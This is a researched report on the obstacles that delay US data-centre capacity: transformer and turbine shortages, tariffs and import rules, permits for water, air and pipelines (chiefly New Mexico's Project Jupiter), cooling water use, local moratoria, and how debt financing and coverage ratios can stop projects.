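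The shortage of gas turbines affects only sites that generate their own power or buy it from a new gas plant. A turbine also needs a transformer to match its generator's voltage to the power line's, so a developer that switches from the grid to gas has to wait for a turbine and still has to wait for a transformer.

### Two and a half years or five?

The averages of 128 and 143 weeks come from Wood Mackenzie's mid-2025 survey of lead times. Other articles round the second figure up to 144. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) still presented both averages as current in August 2026. The average for power transformers fell by 10 weeks in the quarter of the survey, so it may have changed a good deal since then.

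Most of the longer figures are maximum waits rather than averages. Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* put the average at 120 weeks in 2024 but found a range of 80 to 210 weeks (about four years) for large units. pv magazine (2026) reported that analysts at the consultancy PwC also gave four years as the longest wait for high-capacity units. Tom's Hardware's *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled* reports that waits can stretch "to as long as five years", a figure from the research firm Sightline Climate that was reported by Bloomberg. Alimento reports that some utilities place orders five years in advance, but they may order earlier than the lead time requires, to be safe.

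The average also covers transformers of very different sizes. Wood Mackenzie forecast that the United States would be short about 7,400 power transformers in 2025. That is more than the country's entire stock of large power transformers, which a government laboratory estimated at 4,900 to 6,799 in 2024, according to roblh's *The Trouble with Transformers*. Wood Mackenzie's category must therefore include many smaller units, which probably arrive sooner. This would explain why the Energy Department puts the wait for large substation and generator transformers at three to four years, well above Wood Mackenzie's averages.

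Differences in transformer size may also explain why sources disagree about lead times before the pandemic. Sightline gives 24 to 30 months for high-power units before 2020, whereas *24+ Month Lead Times* (Fayyaz, 2026) gives 7 to 14 months for large power transformers before the pandemic. The longest waits have roughly doubled by Sightline's figures, while even typical waits have roughly doubled by Fayyaz's.

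The most recent estimate, in Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* (May 2026), is less alarming, with lead times of over 12 months for most power transformers and over 24 months for the largest. Both figures are minimums, so they don't rule out a four-year wait. A developer that orders a large unit today should probably allow two to three years, or four if it needs one of the biggest. A five-year wait is possible but not typical.

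### How cheap equipment stops an expensive site

Electrical equipment makes up less than 10% of a data centre's cost, according to Tom's Hardware, but the site cannot open without it. Electricity from the line passes through the main transformer, the switchgear and the distribution transformers in turn before it reaches a server, so a missing stage cuts off the power. A site designed for several main transformers can open in part when the first ones arrive.

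Take an invented site that costs $5 billion, of which electrical equipment is 8%, or $400 million. If that equipment comes a year after everything else, the other $4.6 billion sits idle. With money at 8% a year, the cost of waiting is:

$4.6 billion × 8% = $368 million

The developer could pay almost double for all its electrical equipment and still roughly break even, before counting lost revenue or the falling value of the chips. Few other buyers can justify paying that much. Yury Dvorkin of Johns Hopkins University, who led a 2026 study of the shortage, expects manufacturers to deliver first to "whoever can pay the highest premium" (Tuddenham 2026, *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*). He says utilities have to outbid data-centre developers, and their customers pay the premium through their electricity bills (Trapnell 2026, *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*).

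Paying more moves one buyer ahead of another but doesn't increase transformer production in the near term. It can also backfire if a developer outbids its own utility, because the utility may then lack the transformer it needs to connect the developer's site.

### Imports

Imports supplied an estimated 80% of US power transformers and 50% of distribution transformers in 2025, according to a Wood Mackenzie analyst quoted in Industrial News' *Can the US catch up to transformer demand?* Most of these imports come from countries on good terms with the United States. Mexico supplied the largest share, 34% of transformer imports by value in the year to July 2026, according to Climate Leadership Council's *Grid Supply Chain Security* (2026).

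China supplies over 40% of US battery imports and close to 30% in certain categories of transformer and switchgear, according to Tom's Hardware. US imports of "high-power" transformers from China rose from fewer than 1,500 in 2022 to more than 8,000 in the first ten months of 2025. That is more than all the large power transformers in the United States, so most of these imports must be medium-sized. Counting units also makes China look more important than it would by value, because a small transformer counts as much as a 400-ton one.

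Buying from Mexico or South Korea does not entirely remove the dependence on China. The Climate Leadership Council warns that factories in friendly countries may rely on Chinese inputs. It cites the example of rare-earth magnets, where China tried in October 2025 to restrict foreign products containing materials processed in China. China has since paused those controls, and they concerned magnets, so they show only what it might do with transformer parts.

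### Tariffs

Tariffs raise the price of imported transformers and of the metals that American factories need. Under the rules of August 2025, which Wood Mackenzie sets out, the steel and aluminium in an imported transformer carried a 50% tariff and the rest of its value carried the tariff for the country of origin. Suppose the two metals made up 40% of the value of a transformer from South Korea, which faced a 15% tariff:

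(50% × 40%) + (15% × 60%) = 20% + 9% = 29%

Wood Mackenzie estimated that tariffs raised the cost of a whole substation by about 8%. If electrical equipment is a tenth of a data centre's cost, an 8% increase adds less than 1% to the total, which a developer can easily absorb. The indirect effect may be worse for the developer, because more expensive imports send more buyers to the few American factories and lengthen the wait there.

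The steel tariffs were meant to help American steel, but they also gave transformer makers a reason to move the skilled work of cutting and stacking the steel abroad. They applied to imported electrical steel but not to finished cores from Mexico and Canada that met the terms of the regional trade agreement, so transformer makers imported the cores. Wood Mackenzie put the cost of a 20 MVA step-up transformer built in the United States at $1.28 million before tariffs, $1.41 million with imported steel and $1.36 million with an imported core.

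But tariffs did not cause the shortage. In June 2024, before any of the tariff increases, NIAC's *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a federal advisory council report, found that transformer prices were already 80% higher than at the start of the pandemic.

### The August order on foreign equipment

*Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), an executive order of 26 August 2026, lets the government prohibit the purchase, import or installation of foreign grid equipment that it considers a security risk. One concern is that such equipment might allow hidden remote access. The Energy Department has 120 days to write the rules, according to The IT Nerd's *White House order targets foreign-made equipment and software in U.S. power grid* (2026), so the rules are due by 24 December.

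The order's effect will depend on those rules, though some headlines call it a ban on Chinese equipment. Walton (2026) reports in *Trump declares emergency, moves to block some foreign-made equipment from grid* that makers have asked for more clarity, especially about software whose country of origin is hard to determine. Wood Mackenzie estimates that the order could disrupt trade that has totaled more than $22 billion since the start of 2025, nearly all of it with China. Transformers probably account for only part of that sum, because the order also covers batteries, inverters and backup power supplies.

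The order threatens data centres more than utilities. Wood Mackenzie analyst Ben Boucher, cited by Kizhakedath, says utilities have largely avoided Chinese suppliers since earlier restrictions, while data centres turned to them for faster delivery. Wood Mackenzie expects the worst pressure on units of 100 MVA and above. Gordon proposes a narrower rule that would treat parts capable of remote communication differently from steel cores and copper windings. This would address the security concern while still letting in most of the scarce material.

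### Ordering before there is a customer

The surest way to get equipment on time is to order it before the project is certain. In June 2026 the oil company Chevron agreed to build a gas-fired power plant near Pecos, Texas, and sell all its electricity to a Microsoft data centre for twenty years. Global Data Center Hub reports that Chevron had ordered the plant's seven large turbines from GE Vernova about two years earlier, before it had a signed customer, final board approval or a settled design.

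The plant is to supply about 2.67 gigawatts, or roughly 380 megawatts per turbine, starting in 2028, about four years after the order. If Chevron had waited for Microsoft's signature before ordering and the interval had stayed the same, the plant would have started in 2030.

Chevron took a risk, but the shortage reduced it, because another buyer would probably have wanted those turbines if Microsoft had not. A large oil company can also pay for seven turbines without a customer, while a neocloud usually can't because its lenders want a signed tenant before they lend.

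GE Vernova now lets customers pay to reserve places in its production schedule before they know exactly what they will need. These payments give a manufacturer some protection if it expands. In the first quarter of 2026, the company signed agreements for 21 gigawatts of gas equipment, but only 2 gigawatts were firm orders and the other 19 were reservations. The total is therefore a weak guide to how many turbines customers will eventually buy. Applications in the Texas grid queue are a similarly weak guide to eventual demand, although a reservation costs the buyer more than an application does.

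### New factories

Transformer makers have committed nearly $2 billion to North American capacity since 2023, according to POWER. The dates for the first three factories below also come from POWER, and the date for the fourth comes from *Transformer Supply Crunch Isn't Solved by 2029* (Kowalski, 2026).

| Factory | Investment | Product | Expected start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens Energy, Charlotte, North Carolina | $150 million | Large power transformers | Early 2027 |
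| Eaton, South Carolina | $340 million | Three-phase transformers | 2027 |
| Hitachi Energy, South Boston, Virginia | $457 million | Large power transformers | By 2028 |
| Hitachi Energy, Gallman, Mississippi | $528 million | Transformers of 10 to 160 MVA | 2029 |

The Gallman factory will make small and medium-sized power transformers, for up to 230,000 volts (Walton, 2026, *Hitachi to double US production of small and medium-sized power transformers*). These would suit many data-centre substations but not the largest connections.

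Expansions of existing plants come sooner. Rystad Energy expected nearly 200,000 MVA of new capacity worldwide in 2026, with the United States adding the most. If that is a year's output, it equals 2,000 transformers of 100 MVA each. It would support less than 200 gigawatts of data centres because electricity passes through several transformers between the power station and the data centre, and much of the output will replace old units.

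More transformer factories also need more steel for cores. If the one American mill cannot supply enough, the factories will have to import steel or buy finished cores, and the bottleneck will have moved from the factories to their suppliers. Gordon calls for a second domestic supplier and expects the transformer shortage to last through 2030.

The shortage could depend as much on demand as on supply. The Johns Hopkins study finds that if demand stays high, the United States will be almost 15% short of transformers over the next four years. The gap widens to about 25% if a trade dispute cuts off up to 70% of materials from unstable trading partners. If demand grows modestly, there would be enough transformers, but other grid equipment would still be about 16% short. Data centres could account for up to two-thirds of the shortfall, so a fall in AI investment would do more to end the shortfall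 than any single factory would.

### Standard designs and refurbished units

Standard designs would let a factory build the same transformer repeatedly and let one transformer replace another. They suit a hyperscaler that builds many similar campuses, since it could send each transformer to whichever site is ready first. Utilities have more trouble using them because their existing substations differ. For the same reason, Gordon doubts the government could build a useful reserve of transformers.

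Stockpiling works better for small, common transformers. Many utilities stocked up on pole-top transformers in 2022 and 2023, and the later drop in orders helped manufacturers shorten their lead times. Those purchases had presumably made the earlier shortage worse.

A refurbished transformer can arrive sooner than a new one if its rating and voltages suit the site. Supply is limited because utilities are keeping old units in service for longer. Refurbishing also takes some of the same copper and skilled labour as building a new transformer. It can help a single project, but it is unlikely to reduce the overall shortage much.

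### Have large buyers avoided the shortage?

Market-wide averages may overstate the problem for the biggest AI companies. GE Vernova took $2.4 billion of orders for data-centre electrical equipment in the first quarter of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to Global Data Center Hub. POWER reports that engineering firms are securing equipment earlier than ever. A company that ordered transformers in 2024 for a site opening in 2027 has already waited most of the delivery time. Early ordering is one reason to be sceptical of headlines that shortages have delayed or stopped half of US data-centre projects.

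Order figures are weaker evidence that large buyers are mostly on schedule, because they record what customers have asked for but not whether it arrived when they needed it. The surge in orders in early 2026 may even mean that some large buyers ordered late, since with a two-year wait those transformers would arrive in 2028.

Patrick Tarver, a transformer broker, goes further and denies that there is a shortage. Tarver told POWER that a standard substation transformer could arrive 12 to 14 months after the buyer approves the engineering drawings, and blamed utilities' approved-supplier lists for longer waits. Tarver earns a commission on such sales, and the estimate leaves out the time it takes to produce the drawings. But the estimate is close to Rystad's figure of over 12 months for most units. POWER considers the claim hard to verify and notes that utilities have legitimate reasons for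 their rules, including testing and cybersecurity.

For equipment it owns, a data-centre developer can buy from an unfamiliar maker, pay a premium or accept a standard design. It does not have these options for the transformers on the utility's side of the connection, which must meet the utility's specifications and may come from a supplier with a much longer queue.

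## How do land, water and air permits hold up a project?

A developer that has its transformers still needs permission to build and run the site, which no single US office can give. A large campus may need approval from a county council, a water utility, a state environment department, several landowners and a few federal agencies, and a refusal from any one of them can stop the project.

### Who approves a large site

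| Approval | Who decides | How opponents can fight it | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoning | City or county council | Win the council vote, or sue over how the council reached its decision | Often, if building does not start within a set time |
| Water supply | Water utility, or a state office for new water rights | Persuade the utility to decline, or object as a holder of existing rights | Western states can take back rights that nobody uses |
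| Air permit | State or local air agency | Object at a hearing, then appeal to a board or court | For large polluters, generally after 18 months without construction |
| Right of way for a pipe or power line | Whoever owns the land | Persuade the owner to refuse | At the end of its term |
| Interstate gas pipeline | FERC, the federal energy regulator | Protest to FERC, then go to a federal appeals court | If the company misses the opening date that FERC sets |

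Heritage and environmental reviews are usually steps towards one of these decisions. Before a federal agency approves a pipeline, it has to study the environmental effects and consult the state's historic preservation office about archaeological sites and old buildings. Neither review gives anyone a veto, but skipping one gives opponents a good reason to sue, so a missing letter from the preservation office can delay the whole project.

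A developer can also lose an approval after getting it. In December 2023 Prince William County, Virginia, rezoned about 2,100 acres for the Digital Gateway, one of the largest data-centre complexes anyone had proposed. A judge voided the rezoning in August 2025 because the county had not advertised the public hearing properly. Compass, one of the two developers, has since withdrawn.

Some developers start operating before they have a permit. xAI ran gas turbines at its Colossus data centre in Memphis for about a year without one, treating them as temporary units that didn't need a permit, before the county health department approved 15 of them in July 2025. This gets the computers running sooner, but a regulator or court could later order the turbines shut off, and customers would lose compute they were already using.

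### Project Jupiter's air permit

Project Jupiter, the off-grid campus in southern New Mexico over which Oracle sent its force majeure notice, has had trouble with almost every approval in the table. The campus covers 1,400 acres, and its developers have talked of spending up to $165 billion on it. Oracle has leased it for 18 years, with OpenAI as the final customer, according to the project tracker Cleanview. The computers cannot run until the campus's own power plant does, and the plant needs an air permit from the New Mexico Environment Department.

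Jupiter's original plan was for two gas-fired plants, East and West. Burning gas produces nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and contribute to smog. Under US law, a plant like these is a major source if it could emit 250 tons or more of such a pollutant in a year. A major source must have the best available pollution controls, and the permitting agency may take up to a year to decide on a complete application. New Mexico decides on smaller sources much faster. It accepted Jupiter's two applications as complete on 22 January 2026 and had 90 days, until 22 April, to rule on them.

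A plant that could emit more than 250 tons can still qualify as a smaller source if it accepts an enforceable cap, for example on its running hours. The developers asked for caps of 248.90 and 249.97 tons. Knuhtsen and colleagues found that the department returned both applications as incomplete in December 2025. The department calculated that East could emit up to 521 tons and West up to 388, and considered the caps too close to the threshold to enforce.

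| Plant | Possible emissions (tons a year) | Requested cap (tons a year) | Margin below 250 tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 521 | 248.90 | 1.10 tons |
| West | 388 | 249.97 | 0.03 tons |

West's margin is about 27 kilograms a year. To stay within the caps, East would have had to emit no more than 48% of what it was capable of emitting, and West no more than 64%. The two caps total 498.87 tons, almost twice the threshold. Regulators can treat neighbouring plants under common control as a single source, so the developers also risked losing the faster procedure.

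The public response then slowed the process. The department received about 7,155 comments, and two local legislators asked for a hearing. In late March the state's environment secretary, James Kenney, agreed to hold one and moved the decision to 21 July, News From The States reported. By then the department also knew that the developers planned to change their applications.

On 27 April Oracle (2026) announced that up to 2.45 gigawatts of fuel cells from Bloom Energy would replace the turbines and the diesel generators. Fuel cells turn gas into electricity chemically, without a flame, so they produce very little nitrogen oxide. The new target for nitrogen oxide emissions was about 37 tons a year, 93% less than the two caps combined. But the developers had to withdraw the old applications and file a new one, which the state accepted as complete around the beginning of June.

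Fuel cells do much less to reduce carbon dioxide, because the carbon in the gas still ends up in the air. D’Ammassa (2026), in *Project Jupiter air permit hearing set for October in Sunland Park*, gives the projected greenhouse gas emissions as 10.1 million tons a year, about twice Albuquerque's. That is roughly 30% less than under the turbine plan. It is probably also a ceiling, since the campus's planned pipeline could not carry enough gas to produce that much:

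400,000 million BTU a day × 53 kg of CO₂ per million BTU × 365 days ≈ 7.7 million tonnes ≈ 8.5 million US tons

The department set the hearing on the new application for 19 October, and the developers had it brought forward to September. On 23 August the New Mexico Supreme Court halted the process while it considered a challenge from an environmental group, and the September hearing date was lost. Bowling (2026), in *New Mexico’s top court denies Project Jupiter request*, reported on 1 September that the court had refused to let part of the case resume. On 17 September the court unanimously rejected the challenge and lifted the halt, according to Salas (2026), in *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*.

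More doubts about the application emerged in October. Searchlight New Mexico's *Environment Department emails raise questions about Project Jupiter emissions* (2026) reports that state staff had noticed that some estimated pollutant concentrations doubled in recent modelling. By the end of the month, the timetable was also in dispute. Searchlight New Mexico's *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (2026) calls the timetable unrealistic and reports that neither the department nor the hearing officer would officially say so.

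### The pipeline that has to cross state land

The fuel cells also need gas, which is to come through a new pipeline called Green Chile. Transwestern, a subsidiary of the pipeline company Energy Transfer, applied to FERC in January 2026 to build the 17.77-mile, 24-inch-wide line (Federal Register, 2026). Transwestern's contract with the project called for gas by 15 August.

Transwestern chose a shortcut that FERC offers for small additions to an existing network. A company gives notice, and if nobody objects within a set period, it can build without a full review. If someone objects, the company has 30 days to resolve the objection. On 13 April, FERC's staff objected because the state's historic preservation office had not signed off. Oracle and Transwestern failed to get more time, the 30 days ran out, and on 15 May FERC opened a full review. FERC asked for a study of routes that would avoid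 state land, and Transwestern replied under oath that no workable one existed.

Most of the route is on federal land. The Bureau of Land Management approved that part, about 16 miles, after an environmental review of only 14 days, the trade journal P&GJ reported. The remaining tenth of the route, less than two miles, includes some state trust land, which New Mexico manages to raise money for schools and other public institutions.

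In March and again on 15 July, New Mexico's land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, refused to let the pipeline cross state land. She said the project would bring "no significant benefits for state lands" and called its burden on the state's water and natural resources "extreme" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year*). In August, Transwestern moved the pipeline's opening date to 1 February 2027.

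The commissioner's refusal may not be final. Her second and last term ends on 31 December 2026, and the successor voters elected in November could decide differently. FERC could also make the state's consent unnecessary by granting the pipeline a certificate. A company with a FERC certificate can take land for its pipeline through the courts if it pays compensation, and the US Supreme Court ruled in 2021, in *PennEast Pipeline Co. v. New Jersey*, that this includes state-owned land.

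New Mexico has already laid the groundwork for an appeal. Bowling's *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission’s review* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told FERC that the agency's review of the pipeline was "inadequate". Such appeals often fail. Bloomberg Law's *FERC Pipeline Expansion Approval Survives Legal Challenges* (2025) reports that in October 2025 a federal appeals court rejected every challenge to a gas pipeline expansion in the Pacific Northwest, including those by states. Even an unsuccessful appeal can worry lenders and customers for a year or more.

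Oracle has looked for a way to start without the pipeline. Gentin (2026), in *Oracle to consider delivering natural gas by truck to Project Jupiter*, reports that the company has supplied a data centre in Salt Lake City by truck for over a year. Jupiter would be much harder to supply this way. A tanker of liquefied gas holds the equivalent of about 800,000 cubic feet, and the pipeline is to carry up to 400 million a day:

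400,000,000 ÷ 800,000 = 500 deliveries a day

That is one truck every three minutes, day and night. A first stage of 100 megawatts would need only about 20 deliveries a day, which is feasible. But the fuel cells need an air permit however the gas arrives, so trucks would shorten the delay only if the permit were granted before the pipeline was finished.

### Early 2027 or 2029?

In June Oracle still expected to deliver the campus in the first half of 2027, while Knuhtsen and colleagues expected no power before 2029. Events since then have mostly gone against Oracle. *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (Gentin, 2026) reported that construction of the power plant had not begun by mid-October. On 5 November, *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (Gentin, 2026) reported that the state and the developers had jointly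 asked to postpone the permit hearing. It was the first time the developers had wanted a delay. At the start of December the hearing had still not been held, and the project had no air permit or pipeline.

Oracle can meet its date only if the state grants the permit, workers install the fuel cells, and gas arrives, all in about seven months. Oracle might still manage a small first stage supplied by truck, and could then say that delivery had begun. Delivery of the whole campus by June 2027 looks very unlikely.

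The 2029 forecast may be too pessimistic. Fuel cells arrive from the factory as finished units that workers can install in batches, and the pipeline is short. If FERC approves the pipeline during 2027 and the courts don't intervene, the project seems at least as likely to get some power in 2028 as to get none until 2029.

Meanwhile, the developers have kept building. Cleanview found no buildings going up in April 2026, but by November some stood finished without power. Oracle had awarded more than $994 million in contracts in New Mexico by late October (Lopez, 2026, *Oracle awards nearly $1 billion in contracts to New Mexico businesses*). That spending has not brought the opening any closer, because the opening date depends on the power supply rather than the buildings.

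### How much water cooling takes

Almost all the electricity that enters a computer comes out as heat, and many data centres get rid of it by evaporating water. The amount of water depends on the energy used:

annual water (litres) = energy used (kWh) × litres per kWh

Computers that draw 100 megawatts all year use:

100,000 kW × 8,760 hours = 876 million kWh

The site needs about 1.6 billion litres of water a year at 1.8 litres per kWh, a common estimate for evaporative cooling, or about 175 million at the 0.2 litres per kWh that the most efficient operators report. An American household uses about 300 gallons (1,136 litres) a day, so the site could need as much water as 420 to 3,800 homes, depending on how the operator cools the computers.

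The higher figure follows from the physics of evaporation. A litre of water absorbs about 0.67 kWh of heat as it evaporates, so removing 1 kWh takes about 1.5 litres. The minerals stay behind, and the operator has to drain some of the remaining water to flush them out. If the site drains a fifth of its intake, it uses about 1.9 litres per kWh in total. Operators get lower figures by evaporating water only on hot days and cooling with outside air for the rest of the year.

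Dry cooling avoids evaporation altogether. A closed loop of liquid carries the heat to large radiators, and fans blow air over them. The disadvantage is that air removes heat less well than evaporating water does, so the fans work harder, and on hot days the site may also need refrigeration compressors. Suppose, for illustration, that cooling and other overheads add 15% to the computers' electricity use with evaporation and 25% with dry cooling. On a site with 125 megawatts available, the computers can then draw:

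125 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 109 MW with evaporation

125 ÷ 1.25 = 100 MW with dry cooling

Dry cooling thus reduces this site's computing capacity by about 8%. A developer that has waited years for 125 megawatts will be reluctant to lose that capacity. If the site burns gas to generate its own power, the extra electricity for cooling also adds to the emissions that the air agency has to approve. The loss should shrink with newer chips. NVIDIA says that water at 45°C can cool its Rubin systems, and in most climates radiators can supply water at that temperature without compressors.

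Dry cooling shifts some water use to power stations, because it needs extra electricity. For 100 megawatts of computers, the extra 10 megawatts in this example comes to about 88 million kWh a year. A modern gas plant with cooling towers evaporates roughly 0.8 litres per kWh, or about 70 million litres a year for this extra power. That is a twentieth of the 1.4 billion litres the site saves by cutting its water use from 1.8 litres per kWh to 0.2. Dry cooling therefore saves water overall, and its main drawback is the extra electricity.

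Jupiter's design depends on its desert location. At 1.8 litres of water per kWh, 2.45 gigawatts of computers would need almost 39 billion litres a year. The campus is to use a closed cooling loop without evaporation, according to ConstructConnect's *Project Spotlight*.

### Two projects that changed because of water

In 2025 Beale Infrastructure wanted to build a data-centre complex called Project Blue on 290 acres outside Tucson, Arizona. Pima County agreed in June to sell and rezone the land, but the developer needed the city to annex the site before it could get water from Tucson's utility. According to city documents, the project would need around 1,900 acre-feet (2.3 billion litres) a year, which would have made it one of the utility's largest customers. The developer offered to pay for a pipeline for treated wastewater, but the site would have used drinking water until the pipeline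 was ready. On 6 August 2025 the city council voted unanimously against annexation.

After the council voted to refuse the project water, the developer kept the same land but switched to an air-cooled design, which no longer needed the city's water or consent. In December 2025 Arizona's utility regulator approved a contract for the electricity. The new design would use much less water than the original but would probably need more electricity, and residents had objected to the power demand as well.

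In early 2020 Google won environmental approval for a data centre in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, Chile, that could have drawn up to 169 litres of water a second, or 5.3 billion litres a year at that rate. The region was in a long drought, and residents and local officials fought the plan. In February 2024 an environmental court partly reversed the approval and told the authorities to consider how climate change would affect the aquifer. In September 2024, more than four years after the first approval, Google announced that it would drop the old application and start the permit process again with air cooling.

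In both cases the developer could keep the site by changing the cooling. An objection to water use is often easier to meet than one to gas or power lines, because the developer can switch to available equipment without anyone else's permission. Offering dry cooling from the start may avoid the dispute, although it uses more electricity.

### What residents want, and what developers offer

Residents often fear that a data centre will raise their electricity bills. Oracle says the Jupiter campus will generate its own power and pay for it. This is a fairly strong answer, because a site without a grid connection needs no new lines that other customers would help pay for. But the lack of a grid connection also weakens Oracle's case on emissions, since all the campus's power comes from burning gas on site.

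The two sides accept similar figures for greenhouse gas emissions but compare them with different baselines. The developers say emissions fall because they compare the fuel cells with the turbines they first proposed, while opponents compare them with having no data centre at all. KANW's *NM Environment Department schedules October hearing for Project Jupiter air quality permit* (2026) notes that the permit would allow more greenhouse gases than Albuquerque and Las Cruces emit together. An air permit mainly protects local air quality, so the state could find that the plant meets the limits without settling the climate dispute.

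The dispute over water is largely about trust. The closed-loop design is credible, but some residents asked the state for enforceable limits and a public account of all the water the campus will use, including for purposes other than cooling. Unlike a promise in a press release, a limit in a permit or a county contract binds a later owner.

The developers also point to the project's economic benefits. In comments on the air permit, Oracle (2026) cited jobs, $360 million for the county and $50 million for water systems. The $360 million is about 0.2% of the announced $165 billion, but it would mean a great deal to a county of some 220,000 people. However, the body that can refuse an approval is often not the one that would receive the money. The county's $360 million would do nothing for state trust land, so Garcia Richard could consistently say that the project had no significant benefit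 for the land in her charge.

### Moratoria

A moratorium is a temporary ban on new approvals, which gives a government time to write rules. It usually doesn't affect existing permits. In August 2025, St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium just after a developer withdrew its plan for a large site near the city's drinking-water wells.

Proposals for data centre moratoriums have spread to state legislatures. By April 2026 legislators in at least 12 states had introduced bills, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. Sightline Climate found more than 10 new proposals in one month, in states including New York, Michigan, Virginia and Oklahoma, Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* reported. Virginia matters most for compute because it has more data centres than any other state. New Mexico's lawmakers were also considering a moratorium, according to Fierce Network's *Oracle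 does damage control after New Mexico data center backlash*.

Maine came closest to a statewide ban. Its legislature passed LD 307, which would have been the country's first, but the governor vetoed it in April 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues point out that developers had less than 5 megawatts planned in Maine, too little for one large AI cluster. They also count four Indiana counties (Fulton, Marshall, Putnam and White) that had enacted moratoria but had no data centres.

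A moratorium in a place where developers want to build can move capacity rather than prevent it. Singapore paused new data centres from 2019 to early 2022, and many developers instead built across the strait in Johor, Malaysia, under another government's laws. The change of jurisdiction mattered in November 2026, when the United States imposed its new licence requirement on both countries.

### Does opposition stop only weak projects?

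Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that opposition seldom stops a well-funded project that is under way, and that nearly all the projects it has stopped were still only plans, with no equipment on order and no grid agreement. They concede that opposition can add months to each permit and right of way, as it did at Jupiter.

Much of the evidence supports their view. The moratoria in force in April covered places where almost no one had planned a data centre. Axios reports that Sightline was tracking only nine cancelled projects and that most others were just late. Developers are also still starting new projects. Industrial Info Resources' *FERC Approves Six Natural Gas Projects in Six States* reports that $160 billion of US data-centre projects are due to start in the last quarter of 2026.

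Part of the claim is true by definition, however. Knuhtsen and colleagues generally treat a project as past its riskiest phase once it has at least two of secure land, a defined power supply and approved permits. Opponents mostly work by blocking the permits, and sometimes the power supply. A project they stop before it has two of the three therefore never counts as serious, however much money its developer had. Virginia's Digital Gateway is hard to describe as mere speculation, because it had major developers and a completed rezoning, which the court later voided.

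The count of cancelled projects is also too low. Knuhtsen and colleagues themselves say that developers increasingly withdraw before a vote, so that other counties cannot cite a public defeat, and try again where they expect less opposition. Such a project may never enter a database. If the developer builds elsewhere, the compute arrives later or costs more, and nobody records a delay.

Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, reported in September that local opposition and shortages of labour and equipment were threatening even high-profile projects backed by large technology companies. Jupiter, one of the clearest examples, has finished buildings, a tenant and a customer but no permit to run its power plant.

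Knuhtsen and colleagues are probably right that opposition has removed very little of the compute due in 2026, since those sites got their approvals years ago. Their evidence applies much less to 2028 and after. New sites take years to build, so a county that rejects a rezoning today removes capacity that no forecast for 2026 included.

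## How does a failure of financing take compute away?

Project Jupiter's finished buildings earn nothing while they wait for power, but the campus's lenders still expect interest. A developer can have land, permits and equipment and still have to stop because nobody will lend it the rest of the money. A data centre that is already running can also fail if its income no longer covers its debts.

### How borrowed money builds a data centre

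The owners put in the first part of the money. Lenders insist on this equity because it takes any losses before they do. CoreWeave's August 2026 loan covers 70% of the cost of the chips (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting*), and CoreWeave has to find the other 30%. SpaceX, which has a better credit rating, has to put in less. It is leasing up to $51.3 billion of chips from a company managed by the investment firm Apollo, and pays 15% upfront.

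A construction loan usually pays for much of the building. The developer draws it in stages as work proceeds, then replaces it with a longer loan or a bond once the site is open. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report July 2026* (2026) notes that most AI debt so far has paid for buildings rather than chips, and has tended to run for more than ten years.

Chips lose their commercial value much sooner, so they get separate, shorter loans. CoreWeave uses delayed-draw term loans, which let it borrow the money as the chips arrive. The lenders take the chips as security, along with the payments due from the customers who rent them. In March 2026 CoreWeave closed an $8.5 billion loan secured on the equipment that serves one customer, Meta. *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on Landmark $8.5B Financing Facility* (2026), a press release from Kirkland & Ellis, the law firm that advised on the loan,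 describes it as the first of its type to get an investment-grade rating, which means the rating agencies think default unlikely. If Meta stopped paying, the lenders could take that equipment but, with a few exceptions, could not claim CoreWeave's other property.

The customer's contract makes the loan possible. Chips alone are poor security because nobody knows what they will sell for in three years. A contract that commits Meta to pay for several years is much better security, and the loan's interest rate depends largely on which customer signed.

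### Can the income cover the repayments?

Lenders measure a borrower's safety by the debt-service coverage ratio, which is the income available for repaying debt divided by the repayments due. Below 1, the borrower can't pay from its income. If a borrower repays a loan in equal yearly amounts over *n* years at an interest rate *r*, then:

yearly repayment = loan × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

For example, a data centre might have a five-year loan of $1 billion and earn $330 million a year after paying for electricity, staff and other running costs.

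| | Loan at 7% | Loan at 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly repayment | $244 million | $298 million |
| Coverage ratio | 1.35 | 1.11 |
| Coverage ratio if income falls by 15% | 1.15 | 0.94 |
| Fall in income that brings the ratio to 1 | 26% | 10% |

After a 15% fall, both data centres earn $280.5 million. The one borrowing at 7% can still make its debt payments, while the one borrowing at 15% is about $18 million short each year. The two may have identical chips and customers and differ only in their interest rates.

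The borrower at 7% could still breach its loan terms. CoreWeave's August loan requires a coverage ratio of at least 1.35 once the period for drawing money has ended, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026). A ratio of 1.15 would break that condition. Lenders can usually respond to a breach by demanding a higher rate or more security, and eventually repayment of the whole loan, even if the borrower has never missed a payment.

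A minimum ratio also limits how much a new project can borrow. At 1.35, a project that expects to earn $330 million can commit at most $244 million a year to repayments. That supports a loan of $1 billion at 7%, but at 15% it supports only:

$244 million ÷ 0.298 ≈ $819 million

The developer then has to raise another $181 million from its owners or build less. Higher interest rates can therefore reduce planned compute well before anyone defaults.

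### When the customer leaves or the site is late

A customer's withdrawal does the most harm before construction, when the developer has little else to show a lender. Parekh cites a Telegraph report that Microsoft has pulled out as the main customer of the first UK data centre planned by Nscale, a British neocloud. The site is in Loughton, Essex, where the grid may not deliver power until the 2030s. Nscale says its relationship with Microsoft is unchanged and that it is considering other sites and sources of power. But Microsoft and Anthropic make up about 85% of its contracts, so it has few others to borrow against.

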